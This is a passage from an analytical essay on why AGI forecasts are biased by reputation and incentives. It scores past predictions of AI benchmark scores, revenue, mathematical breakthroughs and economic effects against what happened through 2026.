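Forecasters and their critics may both adjust what they say in public to protect their reputations. Scientists rely on criticism from their peers to limit the damage. In the classic account of how this works, *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton named four norms that scientists expect one another to follow. One is "organized skepticism", the habit of suspending judgement and testing every belief against evidence and logic. Another is universalism, which requires scientists to judge a claim without regard to who made it. The meteorologists who dismissed Callendar as a non-expert broke that norm, while Simpson followed it in his objection about moving air.

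Merton attributed scientists' good behavior to checking by colleagues, which made false claims risky, rather than to unusual honesty. He added that this control weakens when scientists address the public, because laypeople often can't tell a sound claim from a spurious one. The control is weak for forecasts of AGI, because nobody can check them until the predicted date arrives and much of their audience consists of investors, journalists and politicians.

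In 1961 another sociologist, Bernard Barber, argued in *Science* that scientists themselves often resist discoveries. He complained that scholars had examined religious and ideological resistance to science much more closely. Lederberg quoted this complaint in a letter to a researcher (*resistance to scientific discovery*, 2004). Barber's causes of resistance included attachment to existing theories, distrust of unfamiliar methods, rivalry between specialties and the low standing of the person making the claim. In one of his examples, a committee rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh as the work of a crank because his name was missing, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it.

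Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, collected Nobel laureates' own accounts and found 19 who had met resistance to their work from other scientists and 24 who had met it from journal editors or referees. When Thomas Cech reported that RNA can act as an enzyme, all three referees at *Nature* criticised his use of words such as "catalysis". But some of the rejections had more mundane causes. *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's first report on the citric acid cycle because it already had seven or eight weeks' worth of letters to print, and another journal published the report within two months.

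Like the stories about Rutherford and Fermi, the list can't show how often critics are wrong, because it includes only scientists who won. If journals reject 60% of the radical papers that turn out to be right and 80% of those that turn out to be wrong, many laureates will have had a paper rejected, even though each rejection was mild evidence against the paper. Caution in peer review also prevents errors, as *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* points out. The same article quotes the botanist Edgar Anderson, who wrote that colleagues usually follow a scientist one jump ahead of them but consider a scientist two jumps ahead eccentric.

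### Shading and exaggerating

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2006 that a forecaster who wants to be thought accurate may have reason to publish something other than her best guess. The direction of her bias depends on how people reward her. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combined two such incentives in one model.

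Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, and a forecaster has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 4%. If the public and private information are equally reliable, her best guess is 3%.

Now suppose she wants clients to think her private information is good. They know that she combines it with public information, so they use her forecast to infer what her own evidence showed. If she forecasts 3%, they will infer that her evidence pointed to 4%. She expects growth of 3%, so she expects them to conclude next year that her evidence was a percentage point too high. If she publishes 2.5% instead, they will infer that her evidence pointed to 3%, which is the growth she expects. She therefore has a reason to move towards the consensus even though she believes it is too low.

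The clients may realise this and stop taking her forecasts at face value. When reputation is all she cares about, her wish to look well informed makes her forecasts less informative, because the clients can learn from her only whether her evidence lies above or below the consensus, not by how much.

A contest creates the opposite incentive. Suppose a newspaper offers a prize to be shared by everyone who correctly forecasts next year's growth. A forecast of 3% gives the forecaster the best chance of being right, but many rivals will be close to it. If she moves slightly away from the consensus, her chance of winning barely falls, because the probability is nearly flat around its peak, while the number of people she would share the prize with falls steadily. In the model, when many forecasters reason this way, she publishes about 3.24%.

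Most forecasters care about both. If the public and private information each have a standard error of one percentage point, the share of weight she gives to her own evidence is

*α* = (√(5 − 4*θ*) − 1) / 2,

where *θ* is the importance of reputation divided by the importance of the contest. Her forecast is 2% plus *α* times the two-point gap between the consensus and her evidence.

| Importance of reputation | Importance of the contest | Weight on her own evidence | Published forecast |
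|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.62 | 3.24% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.50 | 3.00% |
| 33% | 67% | 0.37 | 2.73% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.26 | 2.53% |

The forecaster is honest only when reputation counts for 20%, because the two incentives cancel there. With other standard errors, they would cancel at a different weight. Once reputation counts for half or more, this formula no longer applies, and her forecast conveys only rough information.

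In this model, concern for reputation moves forecasts towards whatever the forecaster's audience already expects, whether that number is high or low. Among academics who expect AGI in the 2040s, a late forecast is safe, while among engineers who expect it in 2028, the safe forecast is 2028. An employee of an AI company who names an early date may therefore be herding too.

The order in which forecasters speak also matters. Marinovic and his co-authors describe an older model, by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which people speak in turn and better-informed people tend to have similar evidence. The second speaker copies the first, whatever her own evidence, because disagreeing would make her look badly informed. When ten forecasters agree, their forecasts may therefore reflect only the first one's evidence.

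### What economic forecasters do

Economists have tested these ideas on their own profession, where many published forecasts can be checked within a year. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum noted that the average of published forecasts beats almost every individual forecaster. Anyone can read that average, so a forecaster who wanted only accuracy would copy it. To explain why many don't, they proposed that employers also pay for publicity, which goes to whoever turns out to be right.

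In their model, forecasters disagree in public even when they fully agree in private. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe there is a 50% chance of 2% growth, a 30% chance of 3% and a 20% chance of 1%. If they care only about publicity, 50 will forecast 2%, 30 will forecast 3% and 20 will forecast 1%. If only ten forecast 1%, each of them could expect a larger share of the publicity than the others, so some of the others would switch. A wide spread of forecasts therefore does not prove that forecasters have different evidence.

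They then sorted 20 years of forecasts from the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* by six types of employer. Economists at banks and industrial companies, which need accurate forecasts for their own planning, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who gain most from being noticed, strayed furthest. The press also made straying less risky by celebrating the winners and seldom naming the worst performers. Denrell and Fang's finding that the best predictor of extreme outcomes had the worst overall record fits this pattern.

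In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont asked whether incentives change over a career. He used *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, which covered 118 economists and 15 computer models, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). For each extra decade of experience, forecasts of economic growth moved a further 0.22 percentage points from the consensus, a large shift when growth is often only 2 or 3%. The older economists' forecasts were also less accurate. The change was concentrated among 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names, while economists who stayed with one employer changed little.

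Eleven people is a small group, and other studies have not all found the same result. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey and contradicted Lamont. It attributed the conflict to a difference in the surveys' methods. One difference is that the Philadelphia survey publishes forecasts without names, so a bold forecast there earns no publicity. Researchers who studied economists' forecasts of interest and exchange rates found the kind of publicity-seeking Laster and his colleagues described, but no tendency to become more extreme with age.

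Evidence on stock analysts is also mixed. Two studies that Marinovic and colleagues review found that analysts exaggerate their private information when forecasting company profits, while a study of their buy and sell recommendations found signs of herding. In several studies, younger analysts herd more than experienced ones. Analysts also herd more when the outcome is further away or more uncertain. AGI is distant and uncertain, which might lead junior researchers in particular to stay near the date their group expects.

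A laboratory experiment suggests that uncertainty has the opposite effect. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had some participants report private information while others judged how well informed they were. Reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain. The theory predicts this, because reporters shade their reports towards a shared expectation, and when that expectation is weak, shading does less to make them look well informed. The experiment also produced behaviour that the standard theory did not predict, so neither result applies neatly to AI.

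### Reviewers and star scientists

Economists compete for publicity, but scientists depend more on other scientists, who decide on their grants and papers. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how reviewers treat novelty. They ran a real grant competition at a medical school, with 150 research proposals on one disease, and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 expert reviewers, which gave 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's names, so reviewers could not favour famous applicants.

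The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own specialty, perhaps because experts see more faults in work they know well. Proposals were assigned at random, so reviewers' choices of what to review are unlikely to explain either result. Nobody knows whether the novel proposals deserved better scores, because the experiment did not measure how the research turned out. If novel projects fail more often, some penalty is reasonable.

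Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens when a leading critic can no longer object. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose eminent scientists survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

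The newcomers' success suggests that the stars' presence had kept good ideas out. It is weaker evidence that the stars suppressed anyone deliberately, because few of them held posts from which they could block rivals' grants or papers. Outsiders may have expected a cold reception and worked on something else. A count of hostile reviews would miss this effect, because work that is never submitted is never reviewed.

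### Caution in climate assessments

Scientists may also understate a danger because they do not want to look alarmist. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and found that several had been too low. Satellites showed the sea rising by about 3 millimetres a year, for example, while the central projection was about 2. They suggested that scientists prize restraint and so demand stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. Years of being called alarmist may also have made them more cautious.

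Later comparisons support this only in part. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched observed temperatures, and 14 did after correcting for differences between assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on climate. Caution had not noticeably distorted most of the temperature projections.

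Sea level is a better test, since it was Brysse's clearest example. *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues, 2025) compared the panel's mid-1990s projections with what happened over the next 30 years. The middle projection was only about one centimetre too low. But the report badly underestimated the most dramatic part of the forecast, how much ice would slide into the sea from Greenland and Antarctica, and other errors offset most of this in the total. Ice flow was very hard to model at the time, so ignorance explains the underestimate at least as well as timidity does.

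### Motives in the debate over AI

Several causes of scientific disagreement also apply to the debate over AI. Martin (1978), in *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour*, argued that links to outside interests and a stake in one's own expertise both shape how scientists respond to unorthodox ideas. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that scientists often defend their own theories long after the evidence has turned against them, but also that many disagreements come from real differences in knowledge.

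Company leaders have the most money at stake. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, two months after Amodei forecast that AI would soon outdo almost all humans. Investors would pay less for a company whose product was decades away. OpenAI has had a financial stake in how AGI is defined, because its agreement with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, which suggests they did not want an interested party to decide.

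Money does not explain every early date, though. Legg settled on 2028 before he had a company to promote. Selection may explain more than salesmanship, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund them. If so, the founders' agreement is weak evidence that AGI is near, even if they are all sincere.

Company leaders also have reasons to sound calmer. Predicting that world-changing machines are imminent invites regulation, and missing a predicted date embarrasses a company in front of its customers. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether they are speaking to investors or a parliamentary committee.

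Safety organisations compete for attention and donations, and both are easier to get if danger is close. *AI 2027*, for example, took its title from its authors' most likely year. A title with their later median date would have been just as accurate but would probably have attracted fewer readers. The choice resembles behaviour in the contest model, in which forecasters gain by standing apart. But the authors also published their medians, so the title does not show that they exaggerated their beliefs.

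Some sceptics have similar stakes. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company based on a different approach, so he too will profit if investors believe his forecast. Academics who have spent their careers on other methods may lose students, grants and standing if larger language models are enough to reach human-level AI, which is the stake in expertise that Martin described.

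Commentators known for doubt resemble Lamont's economists with firms under their own names. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has built a large readership by criticising claims about language models. Narayanan and Kapoor called their newsletter *AI Snake Oil* before renaming it after their thesis that AI is a normal technology. Pinker has written long books arguing that human life has steadily become safer. Announcing that AGI was two years away would hurt their reputations. Alexander's would suffer if he dismissed the danger, because many of his readers know him for taking it seriously.

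None of this measures how much reputation changes anyone's forecast. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading laboratories and universities in the summer of 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory staff. That gap could come from incentives, from access to unreleased models, or from optimists being more likely to join laboratories.

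Marinovic and his co-authors suggest a better test: comparing anonymous forecasts with those given under the forecaster's name. AI researchers who gave later dates in public than in private would be shading their forecasts towards caution, while those who gave earlier dates in public would be exaggerating. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AGI, so claims that researchers privately expect it much sooner, or much later, than they admit rest mostly on anecdotes.

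### Crying wolf

People who warn about AI also worry that they will lose the public's trust if their warnings don't come true. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said at a conference in December 2024 that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because new systems kept coming out without ending the world.

OpenAI's early warning about GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, looked excessive afterwards. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI had said that the model could be dangerous, not that it would cause a disaster. Similarly, proposing to regulate models above a certain size is different from predicting that they will be catastrophic. A 2023 proposal from the non-profit Future Society covered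 some models that companies had already released without harm, so its threshold was poorly chosen, but it was not a failed prediction.

Even well-calibrated warnings will usually look like false alarms. If someone gives a 10% chance of disaster on each of ten independent occasions, there is about a 35% chance that no disaster happens. A listener who takes "10%" to mean "this will happen" will then count ten mistakes, even though the forecasts may have been well calibrated.

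Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms can reduce trust, though the effect varies. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where recent warnings had more often been false. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that false alarms had much less effect on coastal residents of South Carolina deciding whether to leave before a hurricane. Those residents could follow the storm on television and judge the danger for themselves, which few people can do with AI.

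Fear of crying wolf pushes advocates towards vaguer and later warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give a date for the disaster he expects, so no uneventful year can count against him. Forecasters who give dates can be proved wrong, and if 2028 passes without AGI, critics will probably treat the failure as a reason to ignore later warnings, including ones based on different evidence.

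Programmers worked for years to fix software that stored the year as two digits, and little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Many people concluded that the warnings about the year 2000 bug had been foolish. A warning that leads people to prevent harm looks the same afterwards as a false alarm, unless someone can show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

### Correcting for a motive

Readers can correct for a bias if they know its direction and size. In the growth example, someone who knows that a forecaster cares only about the contest can take her published 3.24%, divide its distance from the consensus by 0.62, and recover her evidence of 4% and her best guess of 3%. Readers who don't know her motives can't do this, because a published 2.73% could come from someone who believes 3% and moves her forecast towards the consensus, or from someone who believes about 2.6% and exaggerates.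 For AGI, people don't even agree on what the consensus is, so they can't agree on how far a forecast is from it.

A scored record of past forecasts is more useful than suspicion about motives because it shows how biased the forecaster has been. If an executive's last 20 forecasts took twice as long to come true as predicted, a listener can double the time given in the next one, whether the cause was greed, enthusiasm or ordinary overconfidence.

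A motive to exaggerate weakens a statement as evidence but does not make it evidence for the opposite. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an executive would predict AGI within five years if it were coming by then, and a 60% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a listener who thought AGI by then was 20% likely should raise that to about 27%. If the chance of the prediction were 90% in either case, the ratio would be 1 and the listener should stay at 20%. The prediction would count against early AGI only if executives were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true.

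Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Hinton and Bengio had little to gain professionally from announcing in 2023 that they had been wrong about when human-level AI would come. Narayanan's admission that self-improving AI could break his framework counts for more than a similar remark from someone who sells AI. Such statements can still be wrong, and Hinton may get more attention as a worried pioneer than he would as a contented one.

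If researchers with unpopular views stay silent or never enter the field, readers can't recover what they would have said by adjusting the published forecasts. Averaging forecasts also doesn't help when everyone in a group has the same incentive, because their errors are then in the same direction.

Motives matter least where other people can check the work. METR's staff may have career reasons to find AI progress dramatic, but ErnestScribbler could rerun their analysis of time horizons and get nearly the same doubling time. Motives matter more for the internal evidence that Anthropic redacted, because outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of what it saw.

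## Whose forecasts of AI have come closest

Since 2021, researchers have collected forecasts of how well AI will score on particular tests by particular dates, which can be checked within a few years. The forecasts come from superforecasters, AI specialists, members of the public and people who forecast for money. On tests of ability, AI has usually improved faster than all of these groups expected, and superforecasters have often been further off than AI specialists. Leaders of AI companies came closer on ability but missed several of the dates they named. On economic growth and employment, people who expected little change by now have been right.

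### Early contests on test scores

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, of the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with prizes for predicting AI's best scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI models. One benchmark, MATH, contains problems from mathematics competitions, and another, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Forecasters gave probabilities for the best scores as of June 30 in each of the next four years.

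For June 2022, the contest's forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, up from 6.9% when the contest began. The actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The forecasters expected 57% on MMLU, and the best model scored about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they thought likely. On the other two benchmarks, AI did somewhat better than forecast at understanding videos and somewhat worse at classifying pictures altered to fool it.

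The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended on the deadline. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been slightly too high.

The forecasters were not simply careless. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could express, which may explain part of the error on MMLU. But Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score, and the 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of its forecast. The contest's forecasters expected about 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high. The best score was 94.8% on January 1, 2025, when Metaculus settled Barnett's (2021) question, *What will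 be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked Metaculus's forecasters about level with himself, followed by AI specialists from a separate tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The ranking rests on two benchmarks and includes his own forecasts. The tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, so he could compare its forecasts only with Metaculus's newer ones.

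### The 2022 tournament

The separate tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. The institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and encouraged them to persuade one another. In 2025 it scored the 38 questions whose answers were known. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

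| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school students. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the superforecasters score 3.8 for their forecast of 2.3%, and the specialists score 2.5 for theirs of 8.6%. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.7.

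Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, especially the specialists. The specialists' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the specialists 60 times as much. The specialists may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expect fast progress in general, and AI happened to progress fast.

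Individual forecasters also failed to beat two rules that require no judgement, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to its questions, many of which concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the rule that the trend would continue.

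### The LEAP panel

The institute began surveying a larger panel, known as LEAP, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he joined the panel that August. In October 2026 he compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The table combines his figures with the institute's.

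| Question | Panel's median forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts 75% and public 50% by 2030 | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by end of 2030 | 23% by end of 2026 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, by end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
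| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion by end of 2026 | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Todd's revenue forecast is the only one in the table that may turn out too high. He graded his own forecasts and has a public position to defend, but the panel's forecasts are published, so others can repeat the comparison.

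The clearest error was on FrontierMath, whose problems might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23% of the experts thought AI would score 90% or more by 2030, and it did so more than three years early.

The experts' error on LiveCodeBench looks larger as a percentage than as a number of problems. The benchmark consists of hard programming problems that change every quarter, and the set in question had only 15. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them, or 33%. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight.

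The panel's forecasts of task length were out of date almost before the survey closed. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the best published figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8 METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Todd traced his own errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. He also thought in percentage points, although going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

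Another group did better over a single year. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, most of them early in careers in AI, answered a survey from the AI Digest website. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. They expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on a test of fixing software faults (88% against an actual 81%) and too low on a test of hacking skills (62% against an actual 82%). Although half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, the group still underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion.

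### Famous open problems in mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off about mathematical research. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a new survey in the series that produced the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026.

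Analysts calculated the 2054 median from respondents' answers, and perhaps no respondent gave that year. In earlier surveys in the series, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Both steps involve judgement, and different choices could move the median by some years, but they are unlikely to explain a 28-year error.

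Later forecasts were closer, though still much too late. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. The 17 people who answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) gave a median date of December 2035. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

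In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explained why he put the chance at 40% by 2030. The median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. His main reason was that Hassabis had said in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which press reports suggested was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or a company leader's exaggeration. The solution came within a few months of the date Hassabis had suggested, but from OpenAI.

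Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI companies, as one of the few people to predict this progress. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus wrongly called it "pure fantasy". The phrase itself also gave people nothing to check, much like Wallich's dismissal of *The Limits to Growth* as nonsense.

The exchange is weak evidence about which man to trust in general. In April 2025 Schmidt also predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year, which did not happen. Marcus would have won the million-dollar bet he offered Elon Musk in 2024 against Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

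### Bold forecasts that came late

*AI 2027* contains many predictions that people can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated how fast events had moved compared with it. If the scenario puts an event 12 months after publication and it takes 16, the pace is 75% of what was predicted. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65%. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%.

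The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on the software-fault benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that a company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted in 2025 and was far above the prediction by September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion in annualised revenue and the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion.

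The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging the categories gave 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, but treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, which are less favorable to their own forecast. The result for time horizons varied more. METR's measurements almost exactly matched one path from the model behind the scenario, but showed only 66% of the pace of the curve Lifland and Kokotajlo originally published, which contained an error.

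Company leaders also expected progress too soon. Todd concludes that they were the main group to expect too much, though only by a little. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. The rule fits some of their forecasts about AI's abilities, but others were off by much more.

On September 4, 2026, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, listed 11 prominent predictions. It had settled five and counted one of those as a hit. The misses were Musk's forecast, Hinton's about radiologists, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The hit was the forecast that AI would win an olympiad gold medal, which the site credits to Yudkowsky because he had bet on it against Paul Christiano, an AI safety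 researcher.

These verdicts don't reflect how confident the forecasters were, which varied widely. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal at least a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so neither clearly expected it. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. Amodei's forecast seems to have been more early than wrong, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Musk's was far off. Five forecasts are also too few to show much. Even if such forecasts came true half the time, there would be about a 19% chance of one hit or none in five.

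### Growth and employment

Forecasters did well on the wider economy, mostly because they expected little change. In March 2025 Todd predicted that most of the economy would continue much as normal for a while. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that there have been none.

Earlier studies of AI at work supported the same conclusion. Sarma and colleagues cite Danish research that found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. They also cite a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since both studies.

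AI has had little visible effect on the economy so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow change predicts. This barely favours their view over Todd's, because he predicted the same thing while expecting AGI to arrive soon. Telling the two views apart would require a later date for which their forecasts differ.

The answer also depends on what counts as an effect of AI. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman, who attributed roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025 to the boom in AI investment. Companies were buying equipment and software for AI, so GDP grew whether or not AI had made anyone more productive. Some of the research in their review also suggests that companies have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, even though overall employment has held steady.

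### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

The ledger is meant to collect the most publicized predictions about AI. Predictions attract attention partly because they are extreme, and Musk's would have received much less attention if he had named 2045. A list chosen this way will contain many failures, much as a list of famous dismissals will contain many mistaken experts.

Todd's comparison relies heavily on benchmarks, which have the opposite bias. Researchers usually design a benchmark to be too hard for current models, and companies then train their models to do well on it. Scores on leading benchmarks often reach the ceiling within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. A forecaster who always expects scores to rise quickly will therefore do well on benchmarks, regardless of how well she understands AI. One of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest tested resistance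 to deliberately altered pictures, and progress on it was slower than forecast. If all four had been like that one, the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic.

Small details of wording can also decide the result. In 2023, soon after Steinhardt's deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3% on MATH. That score would not have counted even before the deadline, because the contest's rules did not allow calculators. The best score that counted was 69.6%, which made his forecast look accurate.

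A forecast can score well even if the forecaster expected the wrong thing, as the Millennium problems show. LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave 2% for the end of 2027. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". That would give his 2% an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, although AI solved the problem 15 months before the deadline. Todd called his own 7% "woefully off", but under the same rules it would score 0.005.

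Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked how panel members would describe progress in 2030, so the answers were predictions of other people's opinions. An expert who thought rapid progress had a 10% chance could still have expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Readers pointed out the error in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report.

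### Whether the errors were independent

The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave all four AI outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters did. The likelihood ratios in the specialists' favour were 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for the reading test and 3.7 for the olympiad. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be the product of these, about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood AI better.

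The four outcomes were far from independent. Language models improved at mathematics, exams and reading for largely the same reasons, as companies trained bigger models and found better ways to make them reason step by step. If the outcomes count as a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 and 4 to 1.

The same applies to Todd's list. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench and METR's tasks all reward long chains of reasoning. Revenue is a partly separate test, because customers have to decide that the models are worth paying for, and forecasters underestimated revenue in both 2025 and 2026.

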